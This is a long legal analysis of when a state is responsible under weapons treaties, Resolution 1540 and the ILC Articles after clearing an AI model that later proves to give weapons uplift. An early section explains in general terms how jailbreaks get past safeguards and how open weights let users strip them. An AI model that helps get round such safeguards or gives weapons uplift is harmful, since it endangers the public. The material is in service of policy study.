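# State responsibility when an AI model cleared as safe is later found to help make weapons

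## What is being asked, and which international rules already apply?

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what follows from it. Lawyers developed it over more than a century of disputes about ships, frontiers, foreigners' property and broken treaties, but government testing of AI raises a new question. A government might test an AI model before release and find that it gives no serious help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Some months after the release, researchers show that it does give such help, and someone may already have used it. Has the state broken international law, or has it made a mistake for which it owes other states nothing?

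No treaty in force deals with AI that helps make weapons, so the answer has to come from decades-old weapons treaties, a 2004 Security Council resolution and the general law of state responsibility. These rules are settled, but no court has ruled on such a case, so applying them to an AI model means arguing by analogy. Several newer texts address AI directly, but they are only proposals.

### What a government clears

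Testers look for *uplift*, the extra ability to make or use a weapon that a person gains from an AI model. A model that repeats a library textbook gives almost none, but one that works out why a beginner's experiment keeps failing and explains how to fix it may give a lot. One way to measure uplift is to set two groups the same harmless stand-in task, give one the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far they get. The result depends on the participants' expertise, since advice that greatly helps a novice may be nothing new to an expert.

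Developers add *safeguards* (training, filters and monitoring) to stop a model from giving dangerous help it could otherwise give. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the model that gets past them. A test can measure what the model can do with its safeguards off, or what an ordinary user can get from it with them on. If a government measured only what users could get, one new jailbreak could overturn its finding even though the model had not changed.

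*Clearance* here means a state's finding that a model may be released, or its decision not to object to the release, because tests showed no unacceptable uplift. The term covers both formal licences and looser arrangements where a government institute tests a model, reports nothing alarming, and the government allows the release. Government testers do not claim their methods are conclusive. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

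How much a state can do after wrongly clearing a model as safe depends on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it or switch it off. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its numerical parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with the hardware can run a copy, alter it and remove its safeguards.

### The rules in force

Four existing instruments forbid helping others to obtain prohibited weapons, or require states to prevent such help. They differ in whom the state must not help, and in whether it must also stop private people and companies from providing help.

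| Rule | Binds | Whom the state must not help | Duty to stop private actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, Articles III and IV | Parties | Transfer: anyone. Assistance: states, groups of states, international organisations | Yes, in Article IV |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles I(1)(d) and VII | Parties | Anyone | Yes, in Article VII |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | Transfer: anyone. Assistance: non-nuclear-weapon states | None in Article I |
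| Security Council Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Yes |

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' guide, *Biological Weapons Convention*, summarises Article I as an undertaking never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. A state that lets a company release a chatbot has done none of those things, so Article I will rarely determine whether the state is responsible.

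Article III bans both transfers and assistance, but the ban on transfers covers more recipients. Parties may not transfer the prohibited items to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes a terrorist cell. They also may not assist, encourage or induce "any State, group of States or international organizations", as the National Academies Press copy of the convention words it, to make or acquire such items. A language model mostly supplies advice, which is much more naturally "assistance" than a transfer of agents or equipment, and the ban on assistance does not name private groups.

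This gap is easy to miss because UNODA's guide paraphrases Article III as a promise not to assist "anyone", which is broader than the treaty. The parties have also read the article broadly. Their 2011 review conference declared it comprehensive enough to cover recipients at the sub-national level, and international law allows later agreement among the parties to guide interpretation. A state accused of helping a private group would answer that the treaty uses "recipient" in its ban on transfers, and that the declaration therefore leaves the ban on assistance unchanged. Both readings seem arguable.

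Article IV partly closes the gap. According to UNODA's summary, each party must take the national measures needed to "prohibit and prevent" the development, manufacture, acquisition or storage of biological weapons within its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. This plainly covers private groups. But if a group works in one country with a model that runs on servers in another, it is unclear whether any "development" has taken place in the country with the servers. One can argue that it has, because expert guidance is part of development and the servers are where it happens. On a stricter reading, development happens at the laboratory bench.

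The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has no such gap. Under Article I(1)(d), in the text on the online law library PacLII, each party undertakes never "to assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits to a party. "Anyone" covers a government, a company or a cult, and "in any way" is broad enough to include advice. Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory or under its jurisdiction to do anything the convention forbids to a state, including giving such assistance, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Of all the rules in force, this is the closest fit for an AI model, but its drafters were thinking of suppliers and chemists, and it is an open question whether a model's answer counts as the company "assisting".

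The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is narrower. Article I, as set out in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, binds only nuclear-weapon states, which for the treaty's purposes are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and may not assist, encourage or induce "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or acquire them. The ban on assistance does not cover help to a private group, much as in the biological convention. A country without nuclear weapons that hosts an AI company has no duty under Article I.

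The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* addresses the private groups that these treaties handle badly. In it, the Council decided that all states shall refrain from "any form of support" to non-state actors that attempt to develop, acquire, manufacture or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and their means of delivery. A legal briefing from Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that the Council could make binding rules because it acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. A state cannot escape these rules by staying out of a treaty. The resolution also requires states to adopt and enforce "appropriate" laws and take other "effective" measures to prevent proliferation to non-state actors, according to UNODA's summary, *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

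Those adjectives leave room for dispute. An "effective" measure might be one that works, or one that a competent government would reasonably expect to work. Lawyers call a duty to secure an outcome an *obligation of result* and a duty to make a proper effort an *obligation of conduct*. Whether a state is responsible can depend heavily on which of these a rule contains.

No equivalent treaty covers assistance with cyberattacks. Resolution 1540 applies only to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention and the United Nations' 2024 convention require their parties to make hacking and the supply of hacking tools a crime, but neither prohibits states from assisting cyberattacks or bans a class of cyber weapon. That leaves general international law, chiefly a state's duty not to knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states.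 Governments still disagree about how far that duty extends to cyber operations. If a foreign AI model helped attackers shut down a state's power grid, that state would start with a weaker legal case than one attacked with a nerve agent.

### The proposals, and where they stand

Scientists, campaigners and one government have proposed rules written for AI. The earliest of the three texts is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together researchers from China and the West. IDAIS met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying and some British government officials.

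One of the statement's five "red lines" rules out AI systems that "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the Biological or Chemical Weapons Convention. "Substantially increase" sets an uplift threshold, but the statement gives no number or test for it. An AI system cannot literally violate either convention because it is not a party, but the wording makes sense as shorthand for help that would break the convention if a state gave it. The red line on cyberattacks cites no treaty. It covers only attacks that an AI system executes autonomously and that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, so it would not cover a model that coached a human hacker through the same attack.

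The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers must make this demonstration to domestic authorities. This is close to a clearance system in which the state judges the evidence. The Beijing text has no legal force, and officials and former officials do not bind their countries by signing such a statement.

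A much larger group supports the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. More than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Their examples include bans on deploying AI systems that facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction and on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. On cyberattacks, the campaigners go further than the Beijing signatories, because the Call's example includes attacks that novices could carry out with AI assistance.

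The campaign does not formally endorse any of these examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Later discussions have produced more agreement on topics than on rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on an expert roundtable, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyber-offensive capabilities among seven areas for red lines. It cautions that the specific lines and recommendations do not represent full consensus among participants.

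The campaign's end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass unmet. In September 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, 2026, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*). These requests would make little sense if a treaty were five weeks away. Even the campaign suggested only modest steps for the end of 2026, either a General Assembly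 resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them.

States have no agreed measure of unacceptable uplift, so each sets its own when deciding whether to clear a model. Two governments could therefore test the same model competently and reach opposite decisions.

The newest proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The plan has four guardrails:

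- humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

None of the guardrails mentions weapons. The closest wording, about bad actors, is too general to work as a prohibition. The promises on incident reports and independent checks could matter more in a dispute over responsibility, because they would affect how early a state learns that a model it cleared is dangerous.

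The compact is still an aim, with no treaty text. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law. The compact therefore cannot yet be modelled on such a law. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the effort needs the United States and China to take part.

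A state that cleared a dangerous model in 2026 cannot have breached any of these three texts. The texts could still serve as evidence in a legal argument, because a government that helped write warnings about AI and weapons would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

### What makes a breach a wrongful act

The weapons treaties set out what states must do. A separate set of rules determines when a failure counts as a wrong and what the state then owes. The standard statement of those rules is the articles on state responsibility, usually called the ILC Articles, by the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments regularly rely on them. The Commission calls the duties themselves "primary" rules and the rules about responsibility "secondary" rules. The ILC Articles do not define the primary rules, so they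 cannot add a ban on AI assistance that the treaties lack.

Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. *Attribution* means legally treating the conduct of a person or body as the state's own. A ministry's decision is easily attributed to the state, but a private company's product launch usually is not. Conduct includes omissions, so a government that fails to act on a warning may be as exposed to legal responsibility as one that carelessly cleared a model.

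Neither element mentions fault. In its commentary, the International Law Commission explains that an intention to harm is not a general condition of responsibility. Unless the primary rule requires a mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters". The good intentions of a state's testers are therefore not automatically a defence, and whether they matter depends on the wording of the rule. No provision quoted above specifies what the assisting state must have known. "Encourage" and "induce" imply a purpose, and a state defending itself would argue that "assist" does too because it appears alongside them. A claimant under the chemical convention would argue that "in any way" covers unwitting help.

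For the Commission, whether a breach requires harm to another state also depends on the primary rule. Its example is a treaty obligation to enact a uniform law, which a state breaches by failing to enact it, even if no one is harmed. By the same reasoning, a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that never passed the criminal law required by Article VII would be in breach before any model existed. Other obligations may be breached only when a further event occurs, such as the making of a weapon. The timing of a breach can therefore depend on which rule a claimant invokes.

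Under Article 3 of the ILC Articles, a state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that it complied with its own law, even if that law obliged it to act as it did. A clearance can therefore be valid under a national AI statute and still form part of an internationally wrongful act. Conversely, an agency does not breach international law merely by skipping a step in its own testing procedure.

### Country A and Country B

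A hypothetical case shows how these rules apply. Country A and Country B are parties to all three treaties. Country A has a testing institute, and a private company in Country A runs the model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | A clears the hosted model for release |
| 1 June | Outside researchers show uplift by a new method |
| 10 June | A receives their report |
| 20 June | A group begins to use the model for a prohibited weapon |
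| 24 June | A confirms the finding |
| 5 July | The group's use ends |
| 8 July | A restricts the model |
| October | B discovers what the group did |

A *restriction* is a step short of *recall*: it blocks some uses or some users, whereas a recall withdraws the model from use altogether.

B's legal route depends first on the weapon. If it was chemical, B can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on assisting "anyone" and its Article VII duty to control private companies. If it was biological, B has to argue either that the ban on assistance in Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention covers help to private groups, or that Article IV covers the group's work because it used the company's servers. If it was nuclear, B would rely mostly on Resolution 1540, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance applies only to helping states acquire nuclear weapons. If the group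 built a cyber weapon, B has no weapons treaty to cite.

A acted, or failed to act, at several points. It made its decision on 1 March with the methods it had, three months before anyone demonstrated the new one. The demonstration existed from 1 June but did not reach A until 10 June, which raises the question of *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a state should have known, whether or not it did. A then took 14 days to confirm the report and another 14 to act on it. The group's use began ten days after A received the warning, four days before A confirmed it, and continued for eleven days after the confirmation. A restriction on 24 June, the day of confirmation, could not have prevented the first four days of use, but it might have stopped the rest.

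In a variant of the case, the company publishes the model's weights on 1 April. By the time the researchers demonstrate their method, copies have been circulating for two months. A can still restrict the hosted service on 8 July, but a group that has downloaded the weights does not need the service.

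## When does a private company's model become the state's problem?

Another country could argue that Country A is responsible because the developer's conduct counts as A's own, because A broke a rule by clearing the model, or because A failed in a duty to stop private people from causing harm. Each claim needs different proof. Showing that A's institute made a mistake does not make A answerable for everything the company did afterwards. A claimant who cannot tie the company to the state may still win by showing that A failed to prevent the harm. It is unsettled how the established rules for attributing conduct to a state apply to AI.

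### Whose conduct counts as the state's

A state does not normally answer for private people. In theory, as the International Law Commission observes, the law could charge a state with the acts of every citizen and every company registered there. It avoids this in order to limit responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and to recognise that private people act on their own account. The Commission's exceptions form a closed list unless a state has given some special undertaking. Four of them matter here:

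- Article 4 covers organs of the state, from ministries and courts to local officials.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but have legal power to exercise governmental authority, while they are exercising it.
- Article 8 covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

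| Body | Article 4 | Article 5 | Article 8 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| State-owned developer | Usually no | Only while using public powers | If the state directs the conduct in question | If the state adopts the conduct |
| Licensed private developer | No | No, if the licence only permits business | If the state directs the conduct in question | If the state adopts the conduct |
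| Private tester acting for the state | Usually no | Yes, if the law lets it grant or refuse clearance | Yes, for tests done on instructions | If the state adopts the finding |

The state laboratory is the easy case. Its official conduct is the state's even if staff ignored their orders, because Article 7 covers officials who exceed their authority. It is less clear what counts as conduct when a model produces the dangerous answer. Bérénice Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022) that attribution always rests on something a person did or failed to do. For an air-defence system that fires automatically, she looks to the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits. By the same reasoning, a state laboratory's relevant conduct is its decision to offer the model and keep it running.

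State ownership of a developer is not enough to attribute its conduct to the state. The Commission cites decisions of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which handled claims arising from the 1979 revolution. In one, a state-owned oil company had seized property, and the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the tribunal attributed a company's conduct to the state because the state had used its control to achieve a particular result. A government that owns 60% of an AI company is therefore not responsible for a model launch just because of its stake, but it may be if it ordered the company to launch before the safeguards were ready.

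A licence is an even weaker basis for treating a company's conduct as an act of the state. The Commission's example for Article 5 is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. An AI company releasing a model under licence is like the railway company selling tickets. Article 5 does not apply merely because the law "permits activity as part of the general regulation" of society.

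The leading case suggests that heavy regulation does not amount to control under Article 8. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, considered American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held the United States responsible for its own support but refused to attribute all the contras' acts to the United States, even though the contras were heavily subsidised and highly dependent on it. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, though the Commission notes that the tribunal was deciding a different legal question. A regulator that tests a model and can forbid its release probably has neither kind of control, since it does not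 run the company's operations.

Article 11 applies when a state adopts private conduct as its own. A minister who praises a cleared model or defends it after bad news is only expressing approval, which is not enough. The standard example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants' occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. A government would come closer to adoption if it took over a dangerous model and kept it running for its own purposes.

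A private tester is different because it may be doing the government's work. If the law lets a private laboratory decide whether a model may be released, the laboratory exercises public authority and its decision counts as the state's. If a ministry only hires the laboratory to run tests, Article 8 covers the tests the ministry told it to run. If the laboratory's staff secretly sold the dangerous answers they obtained, the state could argue that this clearly went beyond their assignment. The state's decision to rely on the laboratory's report would still be its own act, as would a decision to accept a developer's tests of the developer's own model.

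### Is a mistaken clearance a breach?

A government testing institute is an organ of the state, so its finding is an act of the state. This is true even if the institute has separate legal personality, because a state cannot escape responsibility under international law by dividing itself into legally distinct parts. It is also true if the finding is called advice. The International Law Commission treats official guidance to the private sector as "clearly attributable to the State", even where it is disputed whether the guidance broke any obligation. Omissions also count as conduct, so a decision not to object to a release is attributable to the state too.

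Attribution establishes only who acted. A claimant must also name the international obligation it says the state breached, because there is no breach "in the abstract", in the Commission's words. None of the weapons rules in force requires a government's assessment of an AI model to be correct, so a mistaken clearance is not in itself a breach, though a state may breach another duty by giving it.

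The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports treating official permission as a possible wrong. *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), a summary by the environmental lawyers' network ELAW, quotes the Court as saying that conduct including the granting of licences to explore for fossil fuels "may constitute an internationally wrongful act". The Court adds that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the wrong is the state's breach of its own obligations and "not the emission of greenhouse gases per se".

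By analogy with oil licensing, a clearance could be wrongful even though the company's conduct remains private. The analogy is limited because advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court was applying climate obligations that have no equivalent for AI testing. A government that licenses oil exploration also expects someone to burn the oil, whereas one that clears a model after honest tests expects it to give no serious help with weapons. The analogy is stronger when a government saw worrying results and cleared the model anyway.

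### Failing to prevent private harm

Most cases will fall under failure to prevent, because private companies build most leading models and states rarely direct their launches. An early case arose in 1923, when assassins on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking the border with Albania. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected "all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue the criminal. Likewise, in the Tehran case, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy and to end the seizure even before it adopted the occupation.

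A more recent judgment distinguishes between committing genocide, being complicit in it and failing to prevent it. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had supported the Bosnian Serb forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995. In its 2007 judgment, summarised in the ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), the Court found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide. It did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide, because the perpetrators were neither Serbian organs nor under Serbia's effective control. It also rejected the claim of complicity, because the evidence did not show that Serbia was fully aware, when it supplied aid, that the forces would use it for genocide. For the duty to prevent, it was enough that Serbia knew, or should have known, of the serious danger.

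A claimant would prefer this route against a state that cleared a dangerous model mainly because the threshold of knowledge is lower, so the claimant would not have to prove that officials knew what a particular user was doing. But genocide is an exceptional subject with its own treaty, and neither the Court nor the ILC Articles laid down a general duty to prevent every kind of wrong. Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, explains that lawyers usually place due diligence, the standard of effort expected of a state in its circumstances, in the primary rules. He proposes making it part of the general law of responsibility, which would help to determine when states answer for private actors. Under the present law, a claimant has to find a duty to prevent the harm in a weapons treaty, in Resolution 1540 or in the general rule about knowingly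 allowing harmful use of one's territory.

The ICJ applied that general rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn of them. The Commission describes the mines as laid by a third state and stresses that Albania's responsibility was "original", meaning that it came from Albania's own failure. A state that knows a model on its territory is dangerous and gives no warning is in a comparable position, although a mine in a shipping lane threatens ships more directly than a model threatens anyone before a weapons maker uses it.

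### Can a clearance count as assistance?

A claimant might go further and argue that the state assisted a weapons programme by clearing the model. Under the general rule in Article 16 of the ILC Articles, a state that aids another state in an internationally wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the assisting state committed it.

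The rule covers only aid to another state, so its wording doesn't cover a terrorist cell that uses a cleared model. Lawyers have debated whether the same principle extends to armed groups, and an analysis on the legal website Just Security treats this as a question of legal risk. A claimant attacked with a chemical weapon by a private group would do better to rely on the Chemical Weapons Convention's wider ban.

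Suppose instead that Country C, a party to the chemical convention, runs a secret nerve-agent programme, and its chemists use the model that A cleared. C breaches the convention, and A would too if it ran such a programme. The answer could differ for nuclear weapons. If C had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, building a bomb would not breach that treaty, and the claimant would have to find another obligation that C had broken.

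The claimant would next have to link the clearance to the programme. According to the Commission, assistance need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the wrongful act. If A's law prohibited release without clearance, the clearance allowed the model to reach C's chemists. If the company could have released the model anyway, the clearance contributed much less. According to an article on Just Security, it is doubtful that aid is closely enough connected to a violation when it merely frees up the recipient's resources for abuses elsewhere. A clearance is more closely connected, because the model itself helps the weapons programme. It is still more remote than the Commission's examples. One is letting another state use one's airfields for an unlawful attack. Another is a 1998 allegation, which Iraq denied, that Sudan had let Iraqi technicians use its installations for steps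 in making nerve gas. In both examples the assisting state gives a particular state access to a facility, whereas a clearance makes a product available to the public.

Knowledge is the biggest obstacle, and lawyers disagree about whether it is enough. The text of Article 16 requires "knowledge of the circumstances", but the Commission's commentary also requires that the state organ "intended" to facilitate the wrongful conduct. A government that knew about C's programme and kept the model available only for the company's tax revenue would have the required knowledge but could deny any intention to help.

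According to Just Security, a 2016 Chatham House paper argues that the difference is "more apparent than real" and that knowledge here means actual or near-certain knowledge. This reading seems sensible, because a state that gives help while almost certain how another state will use it can hardly call the result an accident. The standard is also high. A state that merely should have known would not meet it, though some lawyers would make an exception for one that deliberately avoided finding out.

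On any of these readings, a state that clears a model in honest ignorance does not meet the test for responsibility. The Commission says that a state that does not know how another intends to use its aid "bears no international responsibility" under Article 16. Its reason is that states supplying money or goods do not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse them. That reason applies at least as strongly to a state that only cleared a product for general release.

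A later warning can change this, depending on its content. A report that the model gives uplift is evidence that someone could misuse it, but not that C is doing so. That is probably too general for Article 16, although it may be enough for a duty to prevent. If an intelligence service warned A that C's weapons chemists were using the model, and A could cut off their access but chose not to, A could no longer claim that it did not know.

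A could still argue that leaving a model online is mere inaction and therefore not complicity. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ distinguished complicity, which requires some positive action, from failure to prevent, which can consist of doing nothing. The claimant would have a stronger reply if A had renewed the clearance after the warning or approved an update that made the model more useful to C.

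The chemical convention's ban on assistance does not depend on Article 16, because the Commission accepts that treaties may contain separate bans. Even if the convention's words "in any way" cover some unwitting help, a court would probably hesitate to drop the knowledge requirement altogether. Without it, a state could be in breach because its public university had taught chemistry to a student who later made nerve gas.

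### Can responsibility arise before release?

Boutin, writing about military AI, argues that states can be responsible for how they develop or buy AI systems, even before anyone uses them. She reasons that the law of state responsibility does not always require damage, so a state may be in breach as soon as it violates a duty in developing or buying a system. She derives the relevant duties from human rights law, the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the conventions' first Additional Protocol. The conventions require states to respect the law of armed conflict and ensure respect for it, and Article 36 requires them to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare.

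She concludes from these that a state must test the AI systems it acquires, and that "wilful blindness is not an excuse". Neither secrecy nor technical complexity removes this duty. A state also fails to exercise diligence if it keeps developing a system after learning that the system cannot comply with the law. She notes that many of her arguments are relevant beyond the military.

Her point about timing also applies to civilian models, because it comes from the general law of responsibility. The duty to test fits them less well, because Article 36 concerns weapons and methods of warfare that a state itself studies, develops or acquires, and a company's public chatbot is neither. If A's army bought the same model to help choose targets, A would have to check whether its own use would be lawful, which is a different test from whether a stranger could get help with nerve gas.

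Human rights law reaches further on Boutin's reading, which applies it to private companies and to technology with both civilian and military uses. But the duties she describes protect people within the state's jurisdiction, and the victims of a weapon used abroad will usually be outside it. She also proposes testing and certifying private companies' systems as a way for states to meet their duties, but existing law does not require that method. For a civilian model, a claimant would have to rely on the weapons treaties instead of Article 36 and argue that a state cannot properly prevent weapons assistance without testing. That argument is reasonable for the most capable models, but it is still an analogy.

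Boutin also considers strict liability, under which a state could be responsible for a hazardous activity even if it had been careful. She concludes that this would require new rules. A claimant therefore cannot rely on her account to hold a state responsible for a clearance merely because AI is unpredictable.

### The three claims against Country A

Country B could not easily treat the company's conduct as A's. The company is private, and nothing in the case suggests that A directed the launch or gave the company public powers. If a laboratory in A's defence ministry had offered the model, that would have been A's own conduct. B could then argue directly that A had assisted the group, and the remaining dispute would be over what A had to know to be responsible.

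The clearance of 1 March is A's act because A's own institute made the finding. Researchers later disproved the finding, but that alone does not make the clearance wrongful. B could argue that the institute tested too carelessly. The claim that the clearance itself was assistance looks weak, because on 1 March nobody had demonstrated the uplift and the group did not start using the model until 20 June. Article 16 covers assistance to another state, so by its terms it does not apply to a private group.

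A's position worsened on 10 June, when it received the researchers' report, and again on 24 June, when it confirmed the finding. But A still knew only about the model, not about the group, which B discovered only in October. If the company had told A on 25 June that one account was asking for help with a nerve agent, and A had asked the company to keep the account open, B would have a serious argument that A had assisted the group in breach of the chemical convention. On the actual facts, B's best claim is failure to prevent, and B would focus on the 25 days between 10 June, when A received the report, and 5 July, when the group stopped using the model.

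## Must the state succeed in preventing weapons assistance, or only try properly?

If Country A had to ensure that nobody got help with a weapon from a model on its territory (an obligation of result), Country B could win its claim by proving that the group got such help. If A only had to make a proper effort to prevent this (an obligation of conduct), B would also have to show how A's effort between 10 June and 5 July fell short. None of the weapons rules in force uses either label, so lawyers have to infer the kind of obligation from each rule's wording. Most of the duties to stop private people are probably obligations of conduct, though a claimant could reasonably argue for reading some of them more strictly.

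### A distinction from French contract law

*The Distinction between Obligations de Résultat and Obligations de Moyens* credits the distinction to Demogue, a French scholar who proposed it early in the twentieth century. Under an *obligation de résultat*, a party guarantees a specific result, while under an *obligation de moyens*, or obligation of means, it owes care in carrying out the contract. A haulier who agrees to deliver a crate must deliver it, whereas a doctor must treat a patient competently but does not promise a cure. Diesse's *L'article 1147 du Code civil de 1804 à 2004* discusses how far the distinction rests on Article 1147 of the French Civil Code. That article made a party pay for non-performance unless an outside cause had prevented it, which fits obligations of result much better than obligations of means.

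Whether the state must succeed or only try properly mainly affects what the claimant has to prove. A customer whose crate never arrived has to prove little more than that, but a patient who is still ill has to prove that the doctor was careless. This matters even more between states, because a government usually holds the evidence about its own testing.

### How the terms changed meaning, and changed back

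Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who shaped the International Law Commission's early work on state responsibility, brought the two terms into its draft. The Commission's guide to his reports dates the proposal to 1977. But Ago used the terms differently, with an obligation of conduct requiring a particular course of action and an obligation of result leaving the state free to choose its means.

A rule that a state must test every model before release could be classified either way. Ago would have called it an obligation of conduct, because it prescribes a specific act. In the French sense it is an obligation of result, because the state must carry out the test, and having tried is no defence. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2574th meeting* (1999), Awn Al-Khasawneh complained that the draft had reversed the civil-law meaning, making obligations of conduct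 the more onerous kind. The draft also treated duties of prevention as obligations of result, although most of them require only effort.

Another member, Bruno Simma, observed that the reversal had gone unnoticed for many years and suggested that the Commission take comparative law more seriously. He still thought the distinction useful for interpreting particular duties (International Law Commission, *Summary record of the 2571st meeting*, 1999), but doubted that it could work as a general rule of responsibility.

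James Crawford, who led the final stage of the project, wanted to delete the articles. He thought the French government had made the best case, that the articles classified primary rules and so did not belong in a text about responsibility. No court had cited them. One provision also blurred when a breach occurs, since its commentary suggested that a state could cure a human rights violation by paying compensation later. Crawford replied that a violation remains a violation after payment. Dupuy (1999) had also criticised Ago's scheme in *Reviewing the difficulties of codification*, and a member quoted his verdict that it was "too rigid and too approximate".

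A significant minority hesitated to drop the distinction. The member in charge of the Commission's separate work on cross-border damage argued for keeping it in a developed form, because he did not want duties of prevention to become guarantees. Constantin Economides warned that many states wrongly believed they could never incur responsibility under an obligation of conduct.

The final ILC Articles of 2001 left out the classification, which the Commission mentions only in its commentary. Under Article 12, a state commits a breach when its act does not conform to what an obligation requires, "regardless of its origin or character". B therefore cannot tell from the Articles which kind of duty a weapons treaty contains.

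Courts kept using the distinction in its French sense. In a 1997 dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the ICJ observed that a single treaty may contain obligations of conduct, of performance and of result. It used the distinction again in river disputes in 2010 and 2022. It gave its fullest account of a duty to prevent in the Srebrenica case.

### Srebrenica: a failure of effort, plus an event

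In its 2007 judgment, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide as far as possible, but it does not have to succeed. It incurs responsibility if it "manifestly failed" to take measures within its power that might have helped. "Manifestly" sets a high threshold for breach, so a state that made a debatable choice between two sensible measures would probably not be responsible.

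How much a state must do depends partly on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. The Court considered the state's distance from the events, the strength of its political and other links with those people, and the legal limits on what a state may do abroad. Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serb forces, but the Court found no sign that it had taken any initiative to prevent what followed.

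The duty to act begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The Court said it would be absurd for the duty to begin only once the killing starts. But it also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide takes place, so a state that could have acted and did nothing is not responsible if the danger passes.

For this last point the Court relied on Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the breach of a duty to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs" and lasts as long as the event continues and remains contrary to the obligation. The Commission's example is an arbitration about a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged farmland in Washington State. The breach lasted as long as the smelter emitted the pollution.

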